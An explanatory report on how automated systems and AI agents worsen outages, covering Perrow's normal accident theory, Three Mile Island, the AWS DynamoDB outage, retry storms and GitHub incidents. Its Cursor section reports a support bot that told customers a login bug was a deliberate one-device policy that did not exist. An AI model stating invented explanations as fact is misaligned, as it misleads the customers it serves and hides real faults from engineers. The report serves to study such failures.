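# When an AI Agent Makes an Outage Worse

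## What it means for an AI agent to make an outage worse

In April 2025 a bug began logging some customers of Cursor, an AI code editor, out of their accounts, and the company's AI support agent told people who wrote in that the cause was a new policy, which did not exist. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by using tools, sending messages or controlling a machine. Companies use agents to answer customer mail, look after servers and drive cars, and all of this work depends on other technology that sometimes breaks. An outage is a period in which a service or piece of infrastructure works badly or not at all for the people who depend on it. The cause may be ordinary, such as a faulty update, a full disk or a fire in a substation. An agent that had no part in the cause can still make the outage worse by misreading the fault, explaining it wrongly, taking a harmful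 action, or stopping to wait for help that is slow to come.

The *original fault* is the first failure in an outage. *Amplification* is any harm beyond what that fault would have caused if the agent had done nothing. Suppose a shop's payment server slows down and delays orders for ten minutes. An agent watching the server concludes that the database is corrupt and restores yesterday's backup, erasing a day's orders. The slow server is the original fault, and the lost orders are the amplification.

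The example is also a *coupled failure*, in which two failures with separate causes interact and do more harm together than either would alone. Here, the two failures are the server's slowdown and the agent's wrong diagnosis. An agent can also amplify an outage without malfunctioning. If it keeps repeating a failed request, as its instructions require, it can overload a server that is already struggling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) makes the general point that accidents can happen when parts that are all working interact unsafely.

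### A test with three parts

An agent has made an outage worse if it responded to a fault that would have happened without it, and the harm was greater than the fault alone would have caused.

The first condition excludes an agent that causes an outage in a working system. If an agent deletes a healthy database during a routine clean-up, the deletion is the original fault, and there was no outage to make worse. The remedy in such cases is to stop the agent from breaking things that work. This report is about how an agent behaves when something is already broken and the information it receives may be wrong.

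The second condition requires a link between the fault and what the agent did, so an agent that makes an unrelated mistake during an outage does not meet it. The agent does not have to know about the outage. For example, a support agent that answers a complaint about a bug is responding to the bug's effects, even if nobody has told it that the bug exists.

The third condition is usually the hardest to establish because the same outage can't be run twice. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct what would have happened. In other cases, the original fault could not have produced that kind of harm, as with the vanished orders. The baseline can also be ambiguous. A chatbot that does nothing leaves things much as they would be without it, but a driverless car that does nothing may be stopped in the middle of a junction. For machines that take up space, it is therefore more informative to compare the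 outcome with what would have happened if the machine had not been there than if it had done nothing.

Some cases are borderline. An agent may respond drastically to a trivial error that no customer would have noticed. All three conditions are then technically met, but the agent caused nearly all the harm, so it is a stretch to say that it made an outage "worse". In other cases, the company and its critics disagree about whether the agent or a person's mistake did the damage, and the test can only show which disputed fact matters.

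### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a well-known theory of how small, separate failures can combine into a large one. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) traces the theory to a request he received in 1979 for a position paper on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. His book *Normal Accidents* followed in 1984.

*Accidents, Normal* (Perrow, 2001), Perrow's encyclopedia summary of his own theory, starts from the premise that nothing people build and run is perfect. Designs, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environments can all be faulty, so designers add backups, buffers and alarms. Occasionally, two or more failures, perhaps quite small ones, combine in a way that no designer or training course anticipated. They get past the safeguards and confuse the operators, and in some systems they spread before anyone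 can work out what is happening. Perrow calls this a system accident, or a normal accident, where "normal" means that the possibility is built into the system, though the accident itself may be very rare.

Two properties make a system prone to such accidents. The first, *interactive complexity*, means that the system's parts can affect one another in ways its operators do not expect or see. The essay *when accidents are normal* quotes Perrow's book on interactions "outside the normal production sequence". For example, if a chemical plant uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, a fault can spread between the stages. Feedback loops and components that serve several purposes add to the complexity. So does indirect information, when operators cannot observe the process and must infer its state from instruments.

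*Tight coupling* means that one event quickly forces the next and leaves little slack for correction. The process cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order, and there is only one way to reach the goal. The only buffers are those the designers built in beforehand. In a loosely coupled system, people can pause, change the order or improvise a substitute.

The two properties vary independently, which gives Perrow a two-by-two grid. These are some of his placements:

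| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport, power grids | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, research firms, welfare agencies |

A dam is tightly coupled but linear. If one part fails, the rest may follow, but everyone understands what has happened. A university has many unexpected interactions, but it is loosely coupled, so it can find a substitute for an absent teacher and reverse a mistaken decision next term. Only in the upper right cell do people have to act quickly while they are confused about what is happening.

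Systems in that cell also pose a dilemma about who should be in charge. Tightly coupled systems need central control, because responses have to be immediate and only the top of the organisation sees the whole system, but complex systems need local control, because the people closest to the equipment are the ones who can make sense of an odd combination of small failures. Perrow saw no clear way to have both, short of a massive and inefficient redesign. A company faces a version of the same choice when it decides whether an agent may act on an outage at once or must first pass it to a person.

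Perrow called a failure a normal accident only if everyone had tried hard to be safe and the system failed anyway. He excluded Chernobyl, Fukushima and the Bhopal gas leak because managers had ignored warnings or neglected precautions. In his view, complexity and coupling contributed to these disasters but did not cause them. So a chain of failures in a complicated system is not necessarily a normal accident, and whether an outage involving an AI agent qualifies depends on the details of the case.

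### Three Mile Island

The accident that prompted Perrow's thinking is also an unusually well-documented example of people making worse a fault they did not cause. On March 28, 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of the plant's second reactor, and a relief valve opened to release it, as it should have. When the pressure fell, the valve failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

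The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, established why the operators did not notice that the valve was still open. A light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve *had* closed, and they did not heed other signs that it hadn't.

Emergency pumps then came on automatically and forced in water at 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators were watching the water level in the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the coolant under pressure. They had been trained to hold that level within limits and to avoid filling the system completely. The level was rising because steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water up into the tank, even as the reactor as a whole lost coolant. A rising level would normally mean that there was plenty of water, so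 the operators cut the pumps back to less than 100 gallons a minute. Much of the core lay uncovered for long periods, and more than half of it melted.

The President's Commission was firm that the core would have escaped damage, despite the stuck valve, if the operators had not throttled the pumps. What should have been a minor incident cost an estimated $1 billion or more. With people in the agent's place, the case meets all three parts of the test: the operators did not cause the valve to stick, they responded to what they believed was happening, and their response did most of the harm.

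The control room made the accident harder to diagnose. More than 100 alarms went off early on, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed. *Accidents, Normal* counts four failures in all. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of the four on its own. It credits a newcomer who arrived about two hours in with the insight that kept the whole core from melting. The people who had been there from the start had more information, but they were fitting it into a theory they already had.

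In September 1977, eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps. One of them later explained in Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that "we were told to do it that way". Operators at both plants misread the situation in much the same way, but nothing serious followed at Davis-Besse because the reactor was running at only 9 percent of its power and somebody closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in a memo that the same event at full power might well uncover the core, but no utility received clear instructions before the accident.

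Perrow wrote that "the system caused the accident, not the operators," a line that the essay *High reliability organizations* (2019) takes as typical of him. The Commission did fault the operators for improper decisions, but it also found that their training was deficient, their procedures inadequate and their control room poorly designed for an emergency. Amplification, as defined above, measures what a response added to the harm, regardless of who deserves the blame.

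### Taking over at the worst moment

Four years after the accident, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, published *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on why automation so often leaves people in this position. Bainbridge observed that the designer of an automated plant may regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove them. The operator then keeps whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, mainly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

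People are poorly prepared to do either. Manual skill fades without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge of the process fades too. Operators also need a feel for what the plant is doing at the moment, which no manual contains. In manually controlled plants, they used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act without that feel and with minimal information, when something is wrong and the usual actions won't work.

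Monitoring is also difficult. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can hardly check those decisions as the computer makes them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the problem is too large to contain, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

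Her remedies depend on how fast a failure unfolds. If a process can safely be left alone for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening and shut it down. Failures that unfold in seconds need a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built. For slower emergencies, she recommended simulator practice that emphasizes general strategies, because people can't rehearse faults they haven't foreseen. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training people.

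Part of Bainbridge's argument about human operators in process plants also applies to AI agents, though agents don't get bored or lose skill through disuse. A company may call in an agent only after something has gone wrong, in which case the agent, like her operator, starts out unfamiliar with the system's recent state. An agent may also be like the automation she describes, which works faster than its human supervisor can follow.

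### Objections to Perrow

A group of researchers at Berkeley thought Perrow was too pessimistic. They studied organisations that do dangerous, complicated work under time pressure and seldom have disasters: air traffic control, a Californian electricity grid and the flight decks of US Navy aircraft carriers. Of these, the carriers seemed the least likely to be safe. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes a young crew that turns over almost completely every forty months or so. It attributes the crew's safety record to constant retraining, long-serving petty officers who carry knowledge from ship to ship, and a chain of command that flattens when planes are flying. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has a duty to halt flight operations if something looks wrong, and is not penalised for a false alarm. This partly deals with Perrow's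 dilemma, because everyone on deck can stop the work at once.

Critics of the high-reliability school say it picked the wrong examples. According to Dulac and colleagues, neither air traffic control nor a peacetime aircraft carrier is complex or tightly coupled by Perrow's definitions. Controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, so there is time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send a plane elsewhere. If these systems are safe because they have slack, their record supports Perrow. The political scientist Scott Sagan also tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear arsenal and, by Perrow's account, found the high-reliability view inadequate.

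Rochlin and his co-authors, however, had described their carriers as tightly coupled. This disagreement between specialists about the same flight deck points to a more damaging complaint, that nobody has said precisely enough how to measure coupling and complexity. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that Perrow offers vague definitions and lists of examples, and that he places whole industries on his grid although designs within an industry differ. They add that accident rates do not follow the grid. No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, and airliners rarely crash, while mining, which he ranks as less hazardous, has always been dangerous. They also quote a footnote in which Perrow concedes that he may have judged coupling and complexity partly from a rough idea of how often each kind of system fails,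 which would make his argument circular.

Perrow can answer the criticism about accident rates because his theory concerns only system accidents, and he attributes most accidents in mines and factories to single component failures, which better management could prevent. His critics also wrongly cite chemical plants as dangerous factories that the grid ranks as safe, when his chart puts them in the upper right cell. But the fewer accidents that count, the harder the theory is to test, and Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, complains that the class is very small and its boundaries unclear. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* adds that a long safe record never rules out a normal accident tomorrow, and that whether an event counts as a normal accident can depend on where analysts draw the system's boundary. On measurement, Perrow could point to a 1999 study of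 the petroleum industry by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker, which quantified both properties and, he wrote, supported him.

Perrow's claim that such accidents are inevitable has held up less well than his terms. It rests largely on the argument that safeguards add complexity. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium fitted inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Leveson and colleagues accept that backups add complexity, but note that engineers can also remove a hazard altogether, simplify a design or loosen its coupling, and Perrow himself recommended building systems from separate modules. Even these critics call his identification of complexity and coupling a substantial contribution. The two terms are useful for asking how much time there was to correct a mistake in a particular system and which connections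 its operators could not see, but they do not predict how often it will fail.

### Site reliability engineering and the postmortem

Software companies arrived at similar ideas by a more practical route. Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the practice of keeping large software services running and learning from their failures. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, a standard book on the subject, now has a completely rewritten second edition that covers the effects of AI. After a serious incident, engineers write a postmortem, an account of what happened, what caused it, how they ended it and what they will change. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of the original book, advises teams to decide in advance which incidents require one, such as any loss of data or an outage beyond a certain length. It also says that postmortems must be blameless, a principle it traces to medicine and aviation.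 Engineers writing a postmortem assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, and then ask why that information was wrong or incomplete. A blameless postmortem of Three Mile Island would have focused less on the operators' judgment and more on the indicator light.

Postmortems supply much of what outsiders can learn about an outage, but they have limits as evidence. The company that writes one usually has an interest in how it reads. Perrow also noted that accident investigators blame the conditions they find after an accident, but no one inspects the plants where the same conditions existed and nothing happened. Likewise, if an agent misreads a fault and no harm follows, people seldom have a reason to write it up.

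## The AWS outage of October 2025: automatic recovery that spread the damage

Shortly before midnight on October 19, 2025, a program at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents servers and databases to much of the internet, deleted the network addresses of one of AWS's own databases. Engineers restored them in under three hours, but the outage lasted almost twelve hours more. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) describes no AI agent. Ordinary automation, most of it built to keep services running, caused the first failure and then helped to spread it. The case is a useful baseline for the ones that follow because it shows how much of this trouble can occur without AI.

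### An empty address

The database was DynamoDB, where many other AWS services keep their working data. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates a name into the numerical addresses of machines. DynamoDB sits behind a large, changing fleet of load balancers, which distribute incoming requests, so AWS updates the DNS records automatically. One program, the DNS Planner, regularly writes a plan listing which load balancers should receive traffic and how much. Another, the DNS Enactor, applies the plan. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in separate groups of data centers, so that updates continue if one copy fails.

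That night, two of the copies got in each other's way:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and began to apply it. It then met unusual delays and had to keep retrying.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The second Enactor started a routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
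4. At about the same moment, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the active one, and with it every address for DynamoDB in the Northern Virginia region.

The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so people had to repair them by hand. Perrow's argument that safeguards add complexity fits this fault well. AWS ran several Enactors for resilience, but the fault could occur only because one Enactor could overtake another. Running a single Enactor would have prevented this, although its failure would have stopped all updates.

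From 11:48 PM Pacific time, nothing could open a new connection to DynamoDB in the region. Engineers traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 AM, but they had to repair some of their internal tools before they could go further. They restored the DNS records at 2:25 AM. Customers could not open a support case until 2:40 AM. The support site had moved to another region, as its designers intended, and it could bypass its account-checking system if that system failed to respond. But the system responded with invalid data, so the site locked out legitimate users.

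### The backlog after the repair

EC2 is the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. A program called DropletWorkflow Manager (DWFM) manages the physical machines that host them. It holds a lease on each machine and renews it with a check every few minutes. Those checks relied on the DynamoDB database, so the leases expired one after another while DynamoDB was unreachable. Virtual servers that were already running kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

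When DynamoDB came back, DWFM tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many that the attempts timed out before finishing, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. DWFM had entered what AWS calls "congestive collapse", in which it kept working but made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers moved carefully to avoid doing more harm. After trying several remedies, they limited incoming work at 4:14 AM and began restarting selected DWFM hosts, which cleared the queues. By 5:28 AM, three hours after AWS repaired the original fault, every machine had a lease again.

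That released a second backlog, this time in Network Manager, the program that sends each new virtual server the settings it needs to communicate. It now had hours of delayed changes to work through. By 6:21 AM it was sending settings late, so customers could start new servers but could not always reach them.

### Health checks that removed working machines

The late network settings then disrupted AWS's Network Load Balancer, which spreads a customer's traffic over several machines. A separate subsystem regularly tests those machines and takes any that fail out of service, but it was testing new servers before their settings had arrived. The servers failed some checks and passed others, so the subsystem kept removing working machines and putting them back. This extra work slowed the subsystem, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that took capacity out of service in whole groups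 of data centers. Some customers no longer had enough machines to carry their traffic.

Failed checks that morning were as misleading as the valve light at Three Mile Island. A failed check was supposed to mean that a machine was broken, but it often meant only that the machine's settings were delayed.

AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM, and at 9:36 AM engineers switched off the automatic failover. All the healthy machines returned to service, and AWS says that this resolved the connection errors. Real outages seldom offer such a clear test of amplification: Network Manager was still an hour from normal, so the underlying trouble remained, yet the errors stopped when the automation did. (Elsewhere the summary dates the end of the errors to 2:09 PM, which is when engineers turned the failover back on.)

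Other automated systems caused similar problems. The failed health checks caused servers behind Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, to be terminated, leaving it short of capacity. Redshift, a service for analyzing large data sets, automatically replaces a server whose credentials have expired. It could not get replacements, so some customers' systems were stuck partway through the process and unusable. Engineers stopped the queue of replacements from growing at 6:45 AM but did not restore the last of these systems until 4:05 the next morning, almost fourteen hours after the official end of the outage.

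AWS also disabled the DNS Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could fix the race between them, though the summary does not give the time. Its longer-term fixes keep the automation but limit how fast it acts. One caps how much capacity a single load balancer can remove after failed health checks, and another restricts new work when the queue is long.

### Why an overloaded system can stay down

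Each stage of the outage overloaded the next. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering, defines a *cascading failure* as one that grows over time through positive feedback. Typically, load or errors from one failed part bring down others. In the chapter's simplest example, one cluster of servers handles 1,000 requests a second and another handles 200. If the smaller cluster fails, the larger one receives 1,200, begins to crash, and soon handles far fewer than 1,000.

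Returning the load to its old level may not help. Suppose a service runs well at 10,000 requests a second and starts to crash at 11,000. Google explains that once most of its servers are down, reducing the load to 9,000 will almost certainly not stop the crashes, because each server that restarts gets more requests than it can handle and crashes again. If only a tenth of the servers are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000.

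*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), by Bronson and colleagues, gives a general framework for failures that outlive their cause. A lightly loaded system is stable and recovers from a shock by itself. As its load rises or its capacity shrinks, it becomes vulnerable: it still works, but a large enough shock can make it fail. The shock, or trigger, might be a burst of traffic or a faulty update. A feedback loop, called the sustaining effect, then keeps the system down after the trigger has gone. To recover, engineers usually have to cut the load far below normal or break the loop.

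DWFM's collapse fits the definition of a metastable failure, although AWS does not use that term. The missing DNS record was the trigger, and the sustaining effect was the stream of lease renewals that timed out and rejoined the queue. Repairing DNS removed the trigger but did not stop this loop. The system recovered after engineers limited new work and emptied the queues.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild*, by Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, surveys public incident reports from companies of all sizes for this kind of failure. Presenting the survey, Huang (2022) counted 21 metastable failures in more than 600 reports. They most commonly lasted four to ten hours, and retries sustained more than half of them. Engineers' errors triggered about 45 percent, and spikes in load about 35 percent. The count is probably low, since a short public report may describe what started an outage but omit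 what prolonged it.

Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS, welcomed the 2021 paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because such problems were already well known in control engineering, health care and operations research (Brooker, 2021). Predicting them in a particular system is harder. Five months before the outage, *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper on Amazon's research site, showed how an engineer could combine queueing theory, simulation and emulation to find the conditions that make a service vulnerable. The tests that AWS promised after the outage for DWFM's recovery process have a similar purpose.

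### The arithmetic of retries

Retrying a failed request is sensible when the fault is brief and isolated, but it adds to the load when the server is already full. Google describes a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and the clients send those again a second later on top of the next 10,100. Then 200 fail, then 300, and a shrinking share of the server's work is useful, so an initial excess of one percent can eventually bring the server down.

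Retries multiply when software services call one another in a chain, as they usually do. Code in the browser calls a front end, which calls a back end, which calls a database. If the database is failing and each of the three layers above it makes one attempt and three retries, a single click can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database.

*Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) gives the general form. If an attempt fails with probability *p* and a layer allows *n* retries, the layer makes 1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*ⁿ attempts on average. Across *d* layers with the same policy, the amplification can be no greater than that sum raised to the power *d*. With three retries per layer, the limits are:

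| Chance that an attempt fails | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 6.6 | 12.4 |
| 90% | 40.7 | 139.9 |
| 100% | 64 | 256 |

These are upper limits. When a retry succeeds, the layers above receive no error and have nothing to retry. If only the database is at fault and half of all attempts fail at random, the average is about 2 attempts per request, not 6.6. But when every attempt fails, the number does reach 64. Retries add little load in normal operation and the most in a severe outage, so a bad retry policy is easy to overlook until one happens.

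A *retry budget* limits the extra traffic. Google's *Handling Overload*, another chapter of the same book, describes two that work together. The first allows each request at most three attempts, which alone would let traffic grow to almost three times its normal level when most requests fail. The second has each client track what share of its requests are retries and stop retrying when that share reaches 10 percent, which holds the total to about 1.1 times normal load. Three layers that each kept to this budget could still raise the load to about 1.3 times normal (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.33), so Google also lets only one layer retry, the one directly above the failure. If that layer gives up, it sends the layer above it an error that means "overloaded; don't retry".

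### Backoff, jitter and circuit breakers

A budget limits how many retries a client sends, and *exponential backoff* spaces them out by doubling the wait after each failure, for instance from one second to two, then four. This gives the server time to recover, but clients that failed at the same moment will also retry at the same moment, causing a surge after each wait. Engineers therefore add *jitter*, a random variation in the wait.

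*ContinuityBench* (2026), a study of software that switches to a backup AI model provider when the main one fails, ran into the problem by accident. In the scenario it describes, 100 requests switch over at once to a backup that accepts only 15 a minute. The backup rejects nearly all of them, and each rejected client waits exactly two seconds and tries again. At that rate, 100 clients can send 3,000 requests a minute, 200 times the limit. During the tests, the connecting software crashed and the backup became permanently unavailable. Adding random delays before retries broke up the waves and let the provider's limit reset. But delays don't add capacity, so at 15 requests a minute, the first 100 would still take almost seven minutes.

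A *circuit breaker* cuts off traffic to a service when too many requests fail (for example, more than 10 percent) and later lets some through to see whether the service has recovered. IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* notes that a breaker gives the system two modes of operation, which makes it hard to test, and can slow recovery by blocking requests that a half-working service could have handled. AWS's failover had a comparable flaw because it withdrew machines that could still have done useful work.

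All these protections also work only if the client recognizes when to use them. On May 5, 2026, GitHub, the largest host of software code, was adding machines to its service for running automated jobs when it hit an internal limit. In its availability report for that month, GitHub (2026) wrote that the system already had logic that should have made it back off, but this logic did not run because the error came with an unexpected response code. About 13.5 percent of the jobs that requested a standard machine in the affected region failed.

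Some of the damage is financial, because cloud customers pay for the computing they use, including work on requests that eventually fail. *RetryGuard* (2025) shows that common retry policies can start a retry storm when two services merely add capacity at different speeds. An attacker can also start one with a short burst of traffic, and the victim's retries keep it going after the attack ends.

### When the client is an AI agent

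An AI agent is a client of many services at once, since every web search, file download and language model call is a request to a server. It differs from the clients above in ways that matter during an outage.

An agent can add another layer of retries. The software library it uses to call a tool may try four times before reporting an error. The agent can then call the tool again, and if it also makes up to four attempts, the worst case rises from 64 attempts to 256. Agents also often run several calls in parallel. If these calls share one quota, the agent's retries can use it up and leave none for useful work.

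A conventional client repeats a failed request or gives up, but an AI agent may look for another way to reach the same goal. If it cannot download a file from one site, it may try a mirror, a different tool or a rewritten query. A budget that counts repeated requests would miss these attempts, and a circuit breaker on the first service does not protect the second. The backup provider in *ContinuityBench* failed because traffic arrived from elsewhere. Many agents built on the same model might also choose the same alternative at the same moment, and random delays between retries would not prevent that.

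On the other hand, an agent may understand an unfamiliar error message that a fixed rule would miss, or read a status page and decide to wait. Whether agents do this reliably needs to be tested, and probably depends on their instructions.

The best measurements come from GitHub, where agents are now a large source of traffic. In its May report, GitHub attributed its rapid growth "in large part" to AI-assisted and agentic software development. ITPro's *The GitHub outage explained* also says the boom in AI-driven coding has pushed GitHub's infrastructure to its limit. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) reports that commits, or saved changes to code, rose from 1.4 billion a month in April to 2.9 billion by August. More traffic leaves a system with less spare capacity, which makes it vulnerable in Bronson's terms. But these figures don't separate agents from people, and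 if agents' normal work overloaded a healthy service, that would be the original fault, not amplification.

On August 17, GitHub's traffic reached a new peak, and a component in one of its data centers failed to scale with it. Load balancers ran out of capacity, logins slowed or failed, and at the worst point about 20 percent of web and API requests returned errors. Engineers moved some of the traffic to Northern Virginia. GitHub (2026) reports that delayed replies from the internal service that issues credentials for Copilot, its AI coding assistant, then triggered a hidden retry bug in the code editor VS Code. Traffic to that service rose from a normal 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000. Most of GitHub had recovered by 16:36 UTC, but the credential service did not recover until 21:02. To restore it, engineers reduced retries in their own systems, blocked incoming credential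 requests, and then let traffic back in gradually.

That is a measured tenfold amplification in a product that people use to run AI agents. But GitHub attributes it to a bug in the client, and nothing in its account suggests that an agent decided to try again. In an outage on August 6, machines were also following fixed rules in their code. GitHub (2026) writes in its August availability report that they received canceled jobs and kept retrying them in place of valid work, which created a "self-amplifying backlog".

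*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalog of failures in systems that use several AI providers, lists a retry storm among "multiple agents" during a provider's outage. Its evidence is the *ContinuityBench* tests and a simulation of 100 simultaneous switches to a backup, which confirm the arithmetic of a retry storm but don't show how agents choose to behave. Microsoft's outage of November 2026, discussed below, involved automated accounts. It is plausible that agents worsen outages by deciding to retry or by finding another route, but no such case has been observed yet. To test this, a company would have to log which requests an agent chose to send and which its software repeated automatically, and none of GitHub's reports makes that distinction.

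GitHub is applying uniform retry limits and budgets to the traffic between its services. These limits apply whatever an agent decides, and the agent could also follow them as a rule of its own. On August 26, GitHub still had no automatic circuit breaker for the service that runs developers' jobs. GitHub reports that when a burst of events overloaded one of that service's databases, engineers had to limit traffic by hand. They first set the limits slightly too high to protect the database fully, and then had to raise the traffic slowly, checking the effect at each step.

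## Cursor's support agent and the login bug, April 2025

An agent can make an outage worse without touching the broken system if it gives people a false account of the fault. Cursor's support agent is a clear example. To improve security, Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, had changed how the editor handles sessions, the records that keep a user logged in. In April 2025, users found that Cursor logged them out when they switched computers, and some asked customer support why. Goldman's *A customer support AI went rogue* (2025) reports that an email from "Sam" called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. freeCodeCamp's *That's Embarrassing* quotes more of the reply, which described "one device per subscription" as "a core security feature". Sam was an AI system, and Cursor had no such policy.

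A user posted about it on Reddit and on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and the story spread within days. eWeek reports that some people threatened to cancel their subscriptions and others called the change "asinine". Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, replied on Reddit, "We have no such policy." According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which reprints much of The Register's report, he also said that users were free to run Cursor on several machines, that the email was a mistake by "a front-line AI support bot", and that the company was investigating whether the security change had caused the logouts. On Hacker News, Truell apologized again and said that Anysphere had refunded the developer who raised the problem. He added that the company used AI-assisted replies as the "first filter" for support email and now labeled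 them clearly.

### A bug that looked like a rule

The Register reported that the bug, fixed by then, appeared to be a race condition that created unwanted sessions on slow connections. A race condition is a fault that depends on the order in which events finish, like the one that emptied DynamoDB's address.

Users had worked out part of this themselves. In *[BUG?] Multiple Active Sessions Created When Logging In*, a thread on Cursor's forum, someone logged in once on a Windows machine and saw more than ten new sessions appear in the account settings, while Cursor logged out their other device. Another user found that version 0.48.9 had the problem and that going back to 0.48.7 fixed it. In a different thread, *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices*, a user reported that two Cursor windows on the same computer could log each other out, which a limit on devices could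 not explain.

The extra sessions may have triggered a real safeguard. According to a reply in *Can a Cursor subscription be used on two devices simultaneously*, Cursor's system might treat simultaneous use as abuse and log out one device, though this was unlikely for a paying subscriber using fewer than ten devices at once. If one login looked like ten, the system may have flagged an ordinary customer as a group of people sharing an account. This is an inference from what users saw, and Anysphere's published explanation doesn't go into that much detail.

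### How the agent invented a cause

Little is public about Sam's instructions or the information it could consult, so any account of its mistake is partly a reconstruction. The likely sequence is:

1. A customer described a symptom, that Cursor logged them out whenever they changed computers.
2. Sam had no information about a fault. Truell's Reddit post shows that the company was still investigating the security change *after* the false emails went out, so it probably had no confirmed cause to pass on.
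3. Sam answered anyway. Its job was to deal with support email before a person did, and it neither admitted that it didn't know nor left the question for someone else.
4. The language model behind it wrote a plausible reply. Such models generate text that is likely to follow from what came before. Many software companies limit how many devices a subscription covers, so a sentence about a device limit resembles a great many real support emails. Few support emails describe a bug that nobody has diagnosed yet.
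5. No person or program compared the reply with Cursor's actual terms before it went out.

This is usually called a *hallucination*, a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Amiram Shachar, the head of the security company Upwind, told Goldman that without the right constraints an AI system will "confidently" fill gaps with unsupported information. In this case, the invented policy led the customer to mistake a bug, which the company didn't intend and would like to fix, for something the company had chosen. The two look identical to a customer. The rising water level at Three Mile Island was similarly ambiguous, and the more familiar explanation was wrong there too.

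Truell pointed out that users can see their active sessions in Cursor's settings. That list could have distinguished the two explanations, since ten sessions after a single login would have suggested a bug to almost anyone. There is no sign that Sam could see the list or that it asked a customer to check it. Sam barely qualifies as an agent, because it handled support requests by sending messages and is not known to have used any other tool. Goldman distinguishes it from an autonomous agent that completes tasks.

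### Compared with no answer at all

The bug would have occurred without Sam, and Sam was responding to complaints about it, so the case meets the first two parts of the test. The third part, extra harm, requires a comparison with what would have happened if Sam had never replied.

Some of the customers who left in April would presumably have left even if the support agent had given no answer. In the opening posts of *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices*, people who had received no explanation were already annoyed. One hoped that Cursor would fix the problem "or at least give us an answer", and another, who had used Cursor for six months, was thinking of switching to a different product.

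But the false answer gave customers a new reason to cancel. Those who might have waited a week for a bug fix had no reason to wait once they were told that the problem was a core security feature. This effect is partly documented, as eWeek describes people who believed the policy and threatened to cancel over it. The answer also gave customers no reason to look for a workaround, although going back to version 0.48.7 would have solved the problem for at least some of them. This second effect is inferred, since nobody is known to have said that they stopped looking because of Sam's email.

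It is also only an inference that Sam kept bug reports from the engineers. The forum thread *Auto logout frequently* shows how this could have happened. After somebody replied that "you shouldn't use Cursor on multiple devices simultaneously", several users stopped describing a malfunction and began objecting to a rule. One hoped that Cursor would remove "this limitation", and another asked the team to "reconsider this policy". An engineer searching for reports of a fault could easily have missed both posts. But these users don't mention an email from Sam, so the thread doesn't show that Sam caused this shift. The public row may even have helped the engineers, because it brought the logouts to a co-founder's attention.

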